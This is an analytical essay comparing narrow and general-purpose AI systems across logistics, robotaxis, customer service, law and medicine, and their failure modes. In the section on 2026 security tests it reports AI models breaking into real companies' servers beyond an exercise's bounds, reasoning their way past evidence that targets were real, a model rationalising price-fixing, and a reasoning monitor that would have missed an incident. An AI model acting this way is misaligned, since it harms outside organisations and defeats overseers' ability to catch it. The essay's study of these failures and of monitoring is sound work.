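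C.H. Robinson's adjusted gross profit per tonne of air freight rose by 28.5% in the third quarter, while AI continued to raise productivity, according to STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026). Adjusted gross profit leaves out most staff costs, so savings on labour can't explain the rise. Faster quotes may have helped the company win higher-paying shipments, or the air freight market may have changed.

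Net profit, which does account for staff costs, rose to $198.5 million in the same quarter, according to *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026). But it also depends on freight prices and everything else the company does, so we can't attribute the increase to the agents.

C.H. Robinson also reported gaining market share in the second quarter (Ohlemeier, 2026, *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026*). We would expect this if its agents were better than its rivals' systems. But those rivals can rent similar language models, so the advantage may not last.

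### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are the largest test of a narrow system that does a whole job without a worker present. Alphabet's Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week, a rate of about 26 million a year.

Alphabet reports Waymo's revenue only as part of the combined results of several smaller businesses, including an internet service. Fortune's Joshua Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that these businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. At half a million rides a week, Waymo's revenue is at most about $57 a ride, and probably much less. If the whole loss is Waymo's, it comes to $315 a ride, though much of that presumably comes from spending on research and expansion.

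Even if all of the revenue were Waymo's, Waymo would earn about $1.5 billion a year, less than 2% of the $79 billion that general assistants earn. The $126 billion in Hong's title is what investors thought Waymo was worth in February, which is effectively a forecast of future profits.

California's regulator publishes better data on how the cars are used. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But its cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in the third quarter. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and its cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride.

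Judging by the same data, human labour does not seem to be the reason for Waymo's losses. Remote staff helped its cars about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, they would spend 20 minutes per 100 rides, while human drivers would spend 25 hours on the same trips at 15 minutes a ride. People also clean, charge and repair the cars, but Waymo has eliminated nearly all the driving work.

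To become profitable, Waymo has to spread its fixed costs over many more rides. If each extra ride earned $5 more than it cost to provide, Waymo would need another 1.6 billion rides a year, about 63 times as many as it gives now, to cover an annual loss of $8.2 billion. The actual number would be lower if other businesses cause some of the loss or if Waymo spends less on research once the system is mature, and higher if each new city brings large costs of its own.

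Waymo expands slowly because it operates only in areas that it has prepared and where regulators allow it. It served 15 American cities in late October and was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Freeway access has been unreliable too. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July after a break of more than two months, as Hubbard notes, but paused driverless ones again in November after California barred them. Like UPS with its delivery routes, Waymo has to pay to adapt its system to each new place, which limits how quickly a narrow system can spread even when it works well.

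Waymo may also have to share its revenue with Uber. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* reports that until then, people in those cities can book Waymo's cars only through Uber. Uber's customers are what Teece would call a complementary asset, and they give Uber bargaining power over a company with better technology.

Some of the revenue is a transfer from human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though Waymo may not have caused all of that decline. But Waymo's revenue also leaves out benefits to passengers and other road users, such as fewer crashes.

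### General-purpose robots

Logistics companies such as C.H. Robinson have so far used general-purpose AI mainly for office work. Single-purpose machines still do most of the automated physical work. Humanoid robots are the most visible attempt to change that, since a machine with arms and legs could in principle do any job a person does in a warehouse.

The reported deployments are small. Figure, which makes humanoids, said in November 2025 that its robots had worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and loaded over 90,000 parts, about 72 an hour. Agility Robotics said the same month that its robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Both are company claims from a year ago, and the totals are probably much higher now. But the International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, nearly all built for factory work such as welding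 and lifting.

These deployments are also weak evidence for the value of generality, because the robots had general-purpose bodies but did one repetitive task. A humanoid makes more sense where no single task fills the day. Suppose a single-purpose machine costs $50,000 and a humanoid costs $120,000. The machine is the better purchase for a warehouse with one task that lasts all day. But if the warehouse has three tasks of two hours each, it would need three machines, for $150,000, so the humanoid would be cheaper if it could do all three well enough.

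Robotaxis could also run on general-purpose models someday. In 2024, Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on top of Google's Gemini. It could process only a few camera images at a time, couldn't use the cars' laser sensors and needed a lot of computing power. If Waymo overcame those limits and put such a model in its taxis, the taxis' revenue would count towards general-purpose models.

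## Are customer service and professional work going to specialised products or general assistants?

Customer service, law and medical record-keeping involve a lot of reading and writing, as freight booking does, so businesses in these fields can often choose between a specialised product and a general assistant with similar functions.

### From request to refund

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent has to recognise a refund request, check who the customer is, find the order, compare it with the refund policy, send the money and confirm the payment. A language model can handle the conversation, but the order record, the policy and the payment system belong to the shop.

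The shop also has to decide what the agent may do. It might let the agent read orders and issue refunds of up to $50, but give it no way to change a customer's bank details. The payment system should enforce the $50 limit, because a customer might talk the model into ignoring a limit that exists only in its instructions. Escalation rules set out when a person takes over, for example when a refund would exceed $50, the account looks fraudulent or the customer asks for a human.

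A general assistant can't issue the refund until somebody has set all of this up. Once that is done and the assistant is restricted to refunds, the shop has a specialised product. In customer service, the competition is largely over whether a specialist vendor, the model's developer or the shop itself does the setup.

### Evidence from AI that assists

The best-known study of AI in customer service, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examined a tool that helped technical support agents by suggesting replies, rather than one that replaced the agents. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative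 Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly improved.

A 14% gain would let 88 people do the work of 100. The pattern of gains suggests that newcomers learned the best agents' habits from the tool. Those habits were in the company's own chat records, which a general assistant would not have had.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, where customers first talk to a chatbot and can move to a person if it fails. Some of the human agents received an AI assistant that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The assistant combined Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models with algorithms tuned for Taobao's customer support.

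The assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Taobao agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that the best agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the tool. A support product can please customers without solving more of their problems, which is a reason to be careful with the resolution rates vendors advertise.

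### Resolution rates and staffing

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an assistant it had built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could talk to a person if they wanted to. But it kept the assistant, and by that November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

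Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had helped it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce moved some of the affected staff to other jobs. It also sells such agents, under the name Agentforce, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the cut.

Salesforce also said in early 2025 that Agentforce had resolved 84% of the conversations on its help site and passed only 2% to people. It neither resolved nor passed on the other 14%. Some of those customers presumably gave up, and a vendor that counts customers who leave without complaint as satisfied would report a much higher resolution rate.

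Even an imperfect agent can save a lot of money. 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI亲自下场搅动千亿AI客服市场*, an article on a Chinese technology site, puts the price of Agentforce at about $2 a conversation and the cost of an interaction with a human agent at $13.50. If the AI agent tries first and a person handles its failures, the average cost is

**$2 + (1 − resolution rate) × $13.50**

At a resolution rate of 75%, the average cost is $5.38 a conversation, a saving of about $8. The agent saves money at any resolution rate above 15%. The real savings are probably smaller, because AI agents tend to resolve the easy requests, which take a person less time. If a person would have handled those requests for only $6 each, the saving falls to $2.50 a conversation.

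With the $13.50 figure, each extra percentage point of resolution is worth 13.5 cents per conversation, so a product that resolves 85% instead of 75% is worth $1.35 more, about two thirds of Agentforce's price. A business should be willing to pay a specialist for that improvement, unless the model's developer can provide it too.

### OpenAI's Presence

On July 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched Presence, a product for deploying AI agents in customer service, sales, billing and insurance claims. Each deployment begins with one job, and the agent receives only the data and system access that job requires. The company using it decides what the agent can do, when it needs approval and when a person should step in. The company can test the agent on simulated requests before deploying it. After deployment, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviews conversations that went badly and proposes changes for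 staff to test and approve.

OpenAI's Presence agents are specialised products, even though OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, a general assistant. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) describes them as focusing on relatively narrow tasks. OpenAI's engineers and selected consulting firms set up each deployment, much as a specialist vendor would, rather than leaving companies to give ChatGPT their own policies.

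OpenAI uses Presence on its own English-language phone line and reports that the agent resolves 75% of issues without a person. The improvement process cut the share of calls handed to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. Most of that gain probably came from better instructions and connections, not a better model. This supports the specialists' claim that fitting a model to a job is valuable, but some of the fitting was done by Codex, which is a general assistant by the standard used earlier for coding agents.

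The results come from OpenAI testing its own product on questions about its own services, and the company gives no figure for repeat calls. Its launch customers reported less. The Spanish bank BBVA was "exploring" voice support for everyday banking, IAG was exploring support during events such as severe weather, and SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese.

Presence puts OpenAI in competition with its own customers. 钟 notes that Intercom's support agent Fin uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while agents from Kustomer, another customer-service company, run on OpenAI's. EMARKETER's *OpenAI Presence targets stickier revenues as AI firms release lower-cost models* attributes the move to models becoming cheaper and easier to swap. If a shop can replace the model behind its refund agent in an afternoon, the model's developer has little power over the price. A developer that also runs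 the agent and its connections to the shop's systems is much harder to replace.

### What the falls in software shares mean

Investors had begun selling software shares months before Presence appeared. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* reports that in January, SAP's shares fell 15% after it predicted a slight slowdown in its cloud business, and ServiceNow's fell 13% even though its revenue had beaten expectations. Then Anthropic released plug-ins that adapt its general assistant, Claude Cowork, to particular jobs, including legal work. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reports that the selling began with legal and data companies such as Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom before spreading. A fund that tracks software shares lost more than 14% in six trading days. By April 9 it was down more than 27% for the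 year, and an index of subscription-software companies was down almost 40%, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

After the launch of Presence, HubSpot's shares fell by more than 12% at one point and Atlassian's by nearly 12%, according to 腾讯科技's *下半年，垂直Agent先下牌桌？* (2026), an article from Tencent's technology news service. A 12% fall could mean that investors had begun to see a one-in-five chance of a company losing 60% of its value, so it does not show that they expected these companies to collapse.

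Share prices also moved for reasons that had little to do with customers' choices. Software shares recovered some ground within a week of the launch, and StockStory's *Atlassian, ServiceNow, and Samsara Shares Are Soaring, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributes the recovery to falling interest rates and investors moving money out of chipmakers. Dow Jones' *ServiceNow, Salesforce and Other Software Stocks Surge as the OpenAI Threat Weakens* reports that ServiceNow and Workday had risen more than 9% in a day in June after news that OpenAI might delay its share sale. That rise does suggest investors saw the model developers as a threat.

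But the threat to software companies may come from their customers cutting staff rather than switching to general assistants. Many companies pay for software by the employee. If a business cuts its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, as Salesforce did, it needs 44% fewer subscriptions to the software they used, whichever AI agent replaced them. This could partly explain why the damage was so uneven. Stockopedia reports that shares in Monday.com, whose software helps people track their tasks, fell 72% in a year. Stockopedia expects such products to suffer more than those that hold data that agents need.

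Sales are a better measure than share prices, and so far they look healthier. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue rose 205% to $1.2 billion in Salesforce's first quarter, above the $900 million that TD Cowen analysts had expected, but that is only about 3% of Salesforce's total revenue. In February the investor Paul Wick told S&P Global that there was no real sign of companies dropping large software vendors for programs they had built with AI. McKinsey later found that nearly a third of organisations had decided against buying some software for this reason. This weakens Wick's point, though a firm can cancel a small scheduling program and still keep Salesforce.

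### Contracts and legal research

Harvey and Legora sell AI to law firms and companies' legal departments for work such as reviewing contracts and drafting documents. Harvey said in August 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Menlo Ventures reports that both companies have since rebuilt their contract review to use more autonomous models.

The case that general assistants will absorb specialised products is unusually clear in law. Harvey, a legal AI company, disclosed in May 2025 that seven general-purpose models had outperformed the original version of its system on its own test of legal work, less than a year after it published the test. Contracts are also easy to upload, so a lawyer can try a general assistant without waiting for anyone to connect it to the firm's systems.

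Harvey responded by offering its customers models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, so its product improved whenever those models did. It also arranged access to LexisNexis's collection of cases and statutes. A lawyer who needs to know whether a court has overturned a decision can't rely on a model's training alone. But LexisNexis owns that collection and could one day offer the same access to a general assistant.

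A general assistant's lower price may not attract many lawyers. Suppose the assistant costs $30 a month and a specialised product costs $200. For a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour, the specialised product is worth the extra $170 if it saves another 26 minutes a month. But a firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when its lawyers finish sooner, unless they have other work waiting. Its clients benefit from the time saved, and they may prefer to buy the software for their own legal departments.

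### Clinical notes

Medical note-taking software listens to appointments and drafts the record for the doctor to check. Menlo estimates that American health providers spent about $600 million on it in 2025, and that Microsoft held 33% of the market, Abridge 30% and Ambience 13%. General assistants compete for some of the same work. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for hospitals that can draft discharge summaries and patient instructions.

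A doctor could paste a transcript into a general assistant and would probably get a decent note, but the surrounding work, such as moving text between programs, is the expensive part. If that takes a minute for each of 20 patients a day, a doctor whose time is worth $150 an hour loses about $1,000 of time a month. A product that puts the draft straight into the patient's record could therefore charge several hundred dollars a month more than a general assistant and still be the better purchase.

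The note-taking companies have to get that access from whoever runs the record system. Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, announced its own note-taking tool in August 2025. Epic may be a bigger threat than ChatGPT to a start-up like Abridge, in which case the work would move from one specialised product to another.

Menlo Ventures puts spending on health-care applications at $3.7 billion in 2026, excluding those that model developers sell, about two and a half times its 2025 estimate of $1.5 billion. Spending on applications other than coding tools and chatbots grew 2.7-fold over the same period, so health care grew at roughly the same rate.

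### Absorption, or a customer worth keeping?

General assistants may gradually absorb specialised products in customer service and professional work, because each new model can do more of the work that customers used to pay a specialist for. Or specialists may keep their customers and pay a developer for the underlying model.

腾讯科技 expects some specialised products to disappear from late 2026, especially those that amount to good packaging and a set of prompts. It thinks companies with years of unpublished experimental data or production records will last longer. Its article describes a test in which, in some specialised cases, models analysed molecular structures better after loading a "skill", a package of written expertise and rules. Skills make the choice between the two readings less clear, because if a chemist's expertise becomes a file that any general assistant can load, the customer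 uses a general assistant but the chemist could still be paid.

The software companies' partnerships with model developers suggest that specialists can keep their customers. Anthropic showed a Claude-powered assistant in Slack, which Salesforce owns, in a February presentation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are Salesforce customers, according to iTiger's *AI Crushed Software Stocks. Now It's Saving Them*. The customer relationships are limited evidence, because Anthropic may buy Salesforce's customer database to avoid the nuisance of moving the records, whether or not it would buy Salesforce's agents.

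Rising sales don't prove that specialised products are winning either. In coding, companies other than the model developers nearly tripled their sales in a year while their share of the market fell sharply. The same could happen in law. Suppose a company selling a specialised legal product has $100 million in revenue. If its existing customers, who know the product best, cut their spending by 30% and new customers bring in $60 million, its revenue still grows by 30%.

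Renewals would therefore be more informative than revenue, particularly among firms that already pay for a general assistant. If these firms keep paying the same price for Harvey after two or three new generations of Claude and GPT, absorption is either not happening or very slow. Specialists' margins matter too. A support vendor that charges $1 for each resolved request and pays 20 cents for the model has 80 cents left towards its other costs. If competition from Presence forced its price down to 60 cents, it would have only 40 cents left, even if it kept every customer.

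For now I expect law to move towards general assistants sooner than customer service or medicine, because uploading a contract is easier than giving an assistant permission to issue refunds or edit patients' records. A company could test this by giving a specialised agent and a general assistant the same records, permissions and policies, then counting the requests each resolves that don't come back within a month. It would need to include the cost of setting up both systems and repeat the test with each new model. If the specialised agent's lead shrank, that would suggest general assistants will absorb its work, while a steady lead would mean that it adds something better models don't supply.

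## How do the failures of narrow and general systems differ?

The best-documented failures of narrow systems come from trading and driving, where regulators can demand records. The main evidence so far of failures in general assistants comes from a series of security tests that went wrong in 2026.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of orders that nobody wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, published its reconstruction of the events as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

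The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything turned Power Peg back on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was full.

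In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

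Staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on them too.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average pace, it would have passed the limit in less than a second, which is too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic cut-off.

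The program contained no machine learning, and a careless installation caused the failure. The case is good evidence of how speed affects an ordinary mistake, but it provides little evidence of how learned models fail.

### The flash crash

Knight's loss began with a fault in one firm's software, but on May 6, 2010, programs at several firms helped to cause a crash while working roughly as their owners intended. An investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the American share market, worth $4.1 billion according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post on the official findings. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor's program set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

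Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders buy those 900 and pass them back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program then sells 4,500, although no lasting buyer has appeared. The regulators' final report described this pattern. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

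Share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The selling program wasn't the only cause, since a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders that day. Testing the program by itself wouldn't have revealed the danger, which depended on how other firms' programs reacted.

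### Programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs can also harm other investors while making more money for their owners. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several programs are given an asset's value. If the asset is worth $110 and costs $100, each program can profit by buying it, but heavy buying pushes up the price and shrinks everyone's profit. The programs would earn the most as a group if each bought a little, though any one of them could earn more for a while by buying a lot.

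The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much every action is likely to earn in every situation. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)**

Here *α* is the weight on the latest result and *ρ* is the weight on future profits. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often as training goes on.

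The programs learned to hold back in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading by others, so the last price revealed whether anyone had traded aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. This works like a threat, because a program that trades aggressively for extra profit sets off a period of competition in which they all earn less.

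In noisier markets, prices contain too little information for that, and the programs held back because of a learning error. Suppose aggressive trading earns $10 on average, cautious trading earns $8, *α* is 0.1, and we ignore future profits. One unlucky loss of $50 cuts the estimate for aggressive trading from $10 to $4. The program switches to cautious trading and rarely tries aggressive trading again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of $70 raises the estimate to $16, but the program keeps trading aggressively and soon corrects it. Because only the underestimates last, the programs become too cautious. Once all of them are too cautious, they all earn more than they would by competing.

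In both cases, prices became less accurate and others found it harder to trade without moving prices. Less noise strengthened the first kind of collusion and weakened the second, so a regulator couldn't remove both just by reducing noise in the market.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs made none. That matters in law, since antitrust cases usually depend on evidence of communication or shared intent, but it matters less to investors, who get a worse price either way. A stronger reason for doubt is that the traders were simple programs in an artificial market, so the simulations show that this kind of collusion can arise, but not that real trading firms' programs do it.

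If they did, their owners might never notice. Each firm would see a program earning more than expected, which looks like success.

### Waymo's average and its blind spots

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. The company did the analysis itself, so its choice of comparison deserves scrutiny. Even so, few other AI systems have a safety record based on so much real use.

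On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended it in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

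Waymo then issued two recalls affecting all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. It had recalled thousands of cars over freeway construction zones earlier in the year, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, so the first fix evidently wasn't enough.

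The crash figures and the recalls are compatible, because a car can be much safer than a person in everyday situations and still have a weakness in a rare one. Unlike human drivers, the cars all have the same weakness.

Suppose one in 10,000 human drivers would misread an odd road layout. If 4,488 people drive through it, there is about a 36% chance that anyone gets it wrong, and more than two mistakes would be very unusual. Suppose instead that there is one chance in 10,000 that Waymo's software misreads the layout. The average number of mistakes is the same, but there will almost always be none and, very occasionally, 4,488. In practice the cars wouldn't all arrive at once, so Waymo, unlike Knight, would have time to stop the rest after the first few errors.

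### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026 four AI developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security testing.

Google's Gemini models entered the servers of three companies in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). A Meta model did the same to one company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Both developers were using an outside testing firm, Irregular, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In the largest incident, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July, according to an investigation by the research institute METR (described in Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

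Anthropic found four incidents of its own, and its September assessment gives the most detailed account of the causes. Its models also had internet access because of a configuration error, although they had been told they had none. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, for biased reasoning and recklessness. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

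The models failed to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Mythos 5 was the worst, as stronger hints that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

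These results don't measure how often an assistant would do such things in an office. The models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts in its products. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found no sign of goals beyond the exercise. It was assessing its own models, but it has given METR access to investigate.

Biased reasoning also occurs outside hacking. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. Dou and colleagues' programs reached a similar result without any concept of rules.

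### Limits, monitoring and shared flaws

| | How long it lasted | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Knight Capital** | 45 minutes | Knight could sell the shares, but at a loss |
| **Flash crash** | About half an hour | Prices recovered, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
| **Waymo's freeway errors** | Months, with pauses | An update can reach every car, but the closed-lane fix wasn't ready when Waymo announced the recall |
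| **Anthropic's incidents** | 10 to 34 hours per run | Nobody can reliably recall data that a model has copied |

Knight's program could only trade shares, so it was predictable that the worst it could do was trade too many. A limit on its positions would have contained almost any bug, even one nobody had foreseen. It is much harder to list in advance the harm an assistant could do when it can run code and use the internet. Anthropic's models, for example, went outside the intended bounds of an exercise while still trying to complete it.

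A narrow system is also easier to check, because there is usually a number to compare. The SEC found that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its program with those entering it. With a general assistant, a monitor often has to judge whether an action is acceptable in its context, and that judgement can be wrong. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. Other monitors that Anthropic tested would have caught the attack, which is a reason to use several kinds. The miss is also a reason to keep simple limits where possible, because a model's reasoning can't change a $2 million cap that the software enforces.

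The general systems took far longer to do their damage, which should have made them easier to stop if anyone was watching. According to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, two of the first three organisations that Claude entered hadn't noticed, and Anthropic didn't discover a January incident until August.

Copies of a narrow system usually fail at the same job, whereas a flaw in a general-purpose model can appear in seemingly unrelated products. Most prominent agents run on models from one of three developers, so a refund agent, a contract reviewer and a hospital assistant could share a weakness even if their vendors don't know of each other.

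Such a flaw could be expensive and still hard to see. Suppose 2,000 shops run refund agents on one model, and each handles 50 claims a day worth $40 each. If a new version of the model wrongly approves one extra claim in 100, the shops together lose $40,000 a day, but each loses an average of only $20, which it might attribute to chance. The model's developer is best placed to spot the pattern, but only if it can see enough of the shops' data.

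This risk is partly an inference. The 2026 incidents show the same faults in several of Anthropic's models, but they happened in tests, and none involved many customers' products failing together. Specialised products also limit the damage. A refund agent inherits its model's flaws, but if it has a $50 cap and no access to other systems, it can't do what Mythos 5 did.

### What incident databases can show

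Incident counts can be a misleading way to compare how often narrow and general systems fail, because a single event may be counted twice, with conflicting accounts of the harm. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI-written summaries, has two entries from the same day in August 2026 that appear to describe the same Meta test. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) classifies the event as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) states that no damage occurred.

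Better editing could fix that, but it couldn't reveal failures that nobody reports. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The SEC described that loss in its order about the much larger one that led to Knight's collapse in August 2012. Other trading firms have presumably had similar losses that never became public. General assistants from famous companies attract far more press coverage, so a database built from news reports will tend to overstate their share of failures.

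A count of failures also has to be divided by the number of runs examined to give a failure rate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found six runs in which a model had entered real systems, or one in 23,500. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven, or one in 69 million. Neither rate measures a customer's risk per task, because most of those transcripts gave the model little opportunity to do anything similar.

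Databases can be used to show that a kind of failure is possible and to find common causes, such as the testing firm that Meta and Google shared, but they are less useful for comparing how often narrow and general systems fail. That comparison would require the number of failures of similar severity per task or per hour of use. Waymo's crashes per mile come close for one narrow system, but no comparable public figure exists for trading programs or general assistants.

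## Which systems need the most safety attention under each prediction?

Comparable failure rates aren't available for most AI systems, so one option is to use economic value to decide which ones to examine. The argument is that companies deploy profitable systems more widely, which exposes more people to their failures and increases the expected harm. If all of that holds, the systems forecast to produce the most value are also the ones to expect the most harm from.

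### From value to expected harm

Revenue is a poor measure of how widely companies use a system. Open-weight models are so cheap that they would rank far lower by revenue than by the amount of work they do. A trading firm can earn billions from programs that run in a few data centres.

A system can be widely deployed and still expose few people to serious loss. UPS's ORION plans routes for 55,000 drivers, but a bad route mostly wastes fuel, and the driver can ignore it. An agent that moves customers' money at a single bank could expose more people to serious loss than ORION does.

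Harm can fall as exposure grows, because developers learn from use. If a system's use doubles while its failure rate per use falls by 60%, the number of failures falls by 20%.

It is better to estimate the harm directly:

**expected harm per year = uses per year × chance of a serious failure per use × average harm per failure**

The best place to spend the next dollar also depends on how much of that harm more work would prevent:

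**benefit of extra safety work = expected harm × share of it that the work prevents**

That share tends to be small where many people already work on the problem. Suppose each doubling of safety spending removes a fifth of the remaining harm, and a funder has $5 million for one of two invented systems:

| | Trading system | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $500 million |
| Uses per year | 10 billion orders | 100 million tasks |
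| Chance of a serious failure per use | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Average harm per failure | $200 million | $150 million |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$400 million** | **$150 million** |
| Current safety spending | $500 million | $5 million |
| **Harm prevented by $5 million more** | **$1.3 million** | **$30 million** |

The extra money would double safety spending on the hospital agent but raise spending on the trading system by only 1%. It should go to the hospital agent, even though that agent has a fortieth of the trading system's revenue and less than half its expected harm. The trading system would be the better choice only if doubling the spending on the hospital agent removed less than about 0.9% of that agent's harm.

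The trading firm also has good reason to pay for its own safety work, because it bears much of the loss when its software fails, as Knight did. When a hospital agent fails, much of the harm falls on patients.

Average harm is the hardest number to estimate because a very rare disaster can account for most of it. If the hospital agent's model had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of contributing to a $10 trillion disaster, that risk alone would add $100 million to its expected annual harm. Neither a record of ordinary failures nor the system's revenue could confirm or rule out such an estimate. Much of the disagreement over priorities is about these rare cases.

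Value is still useful for comparing similar systems. If two refund agents have the same permissions but one has ten times the sales, it makes sense to test the one with more sales first. Regulators and researchers can also use a forecast of value to work out early which expertise they will need, which helps because training people and developing tests take years.

### What each outcome would require

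If narrow systems dominate, most safety work has to happen sector by sector, since testing how a car brakes doesn't help check a trading program. Hard limits on what each system can do, like the one Knight failed to enforce, would prevent a lot of harm. Shutdown rules also have to fit the job. A trading firm can cancel its orders at once, but a car that stops abruptly on a freeway creates a new danger, so it needs a safe way to pull over.

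Regulators would also have to watch how narrow systems affect each other. Nobody can test every combination in advance, because twenty trading programs already form 190 pairs, and a failure can involve more than two firms, as the flash crash did. A market-wide pause is more practical because it doesn't require knowing which programs caused the trouble.

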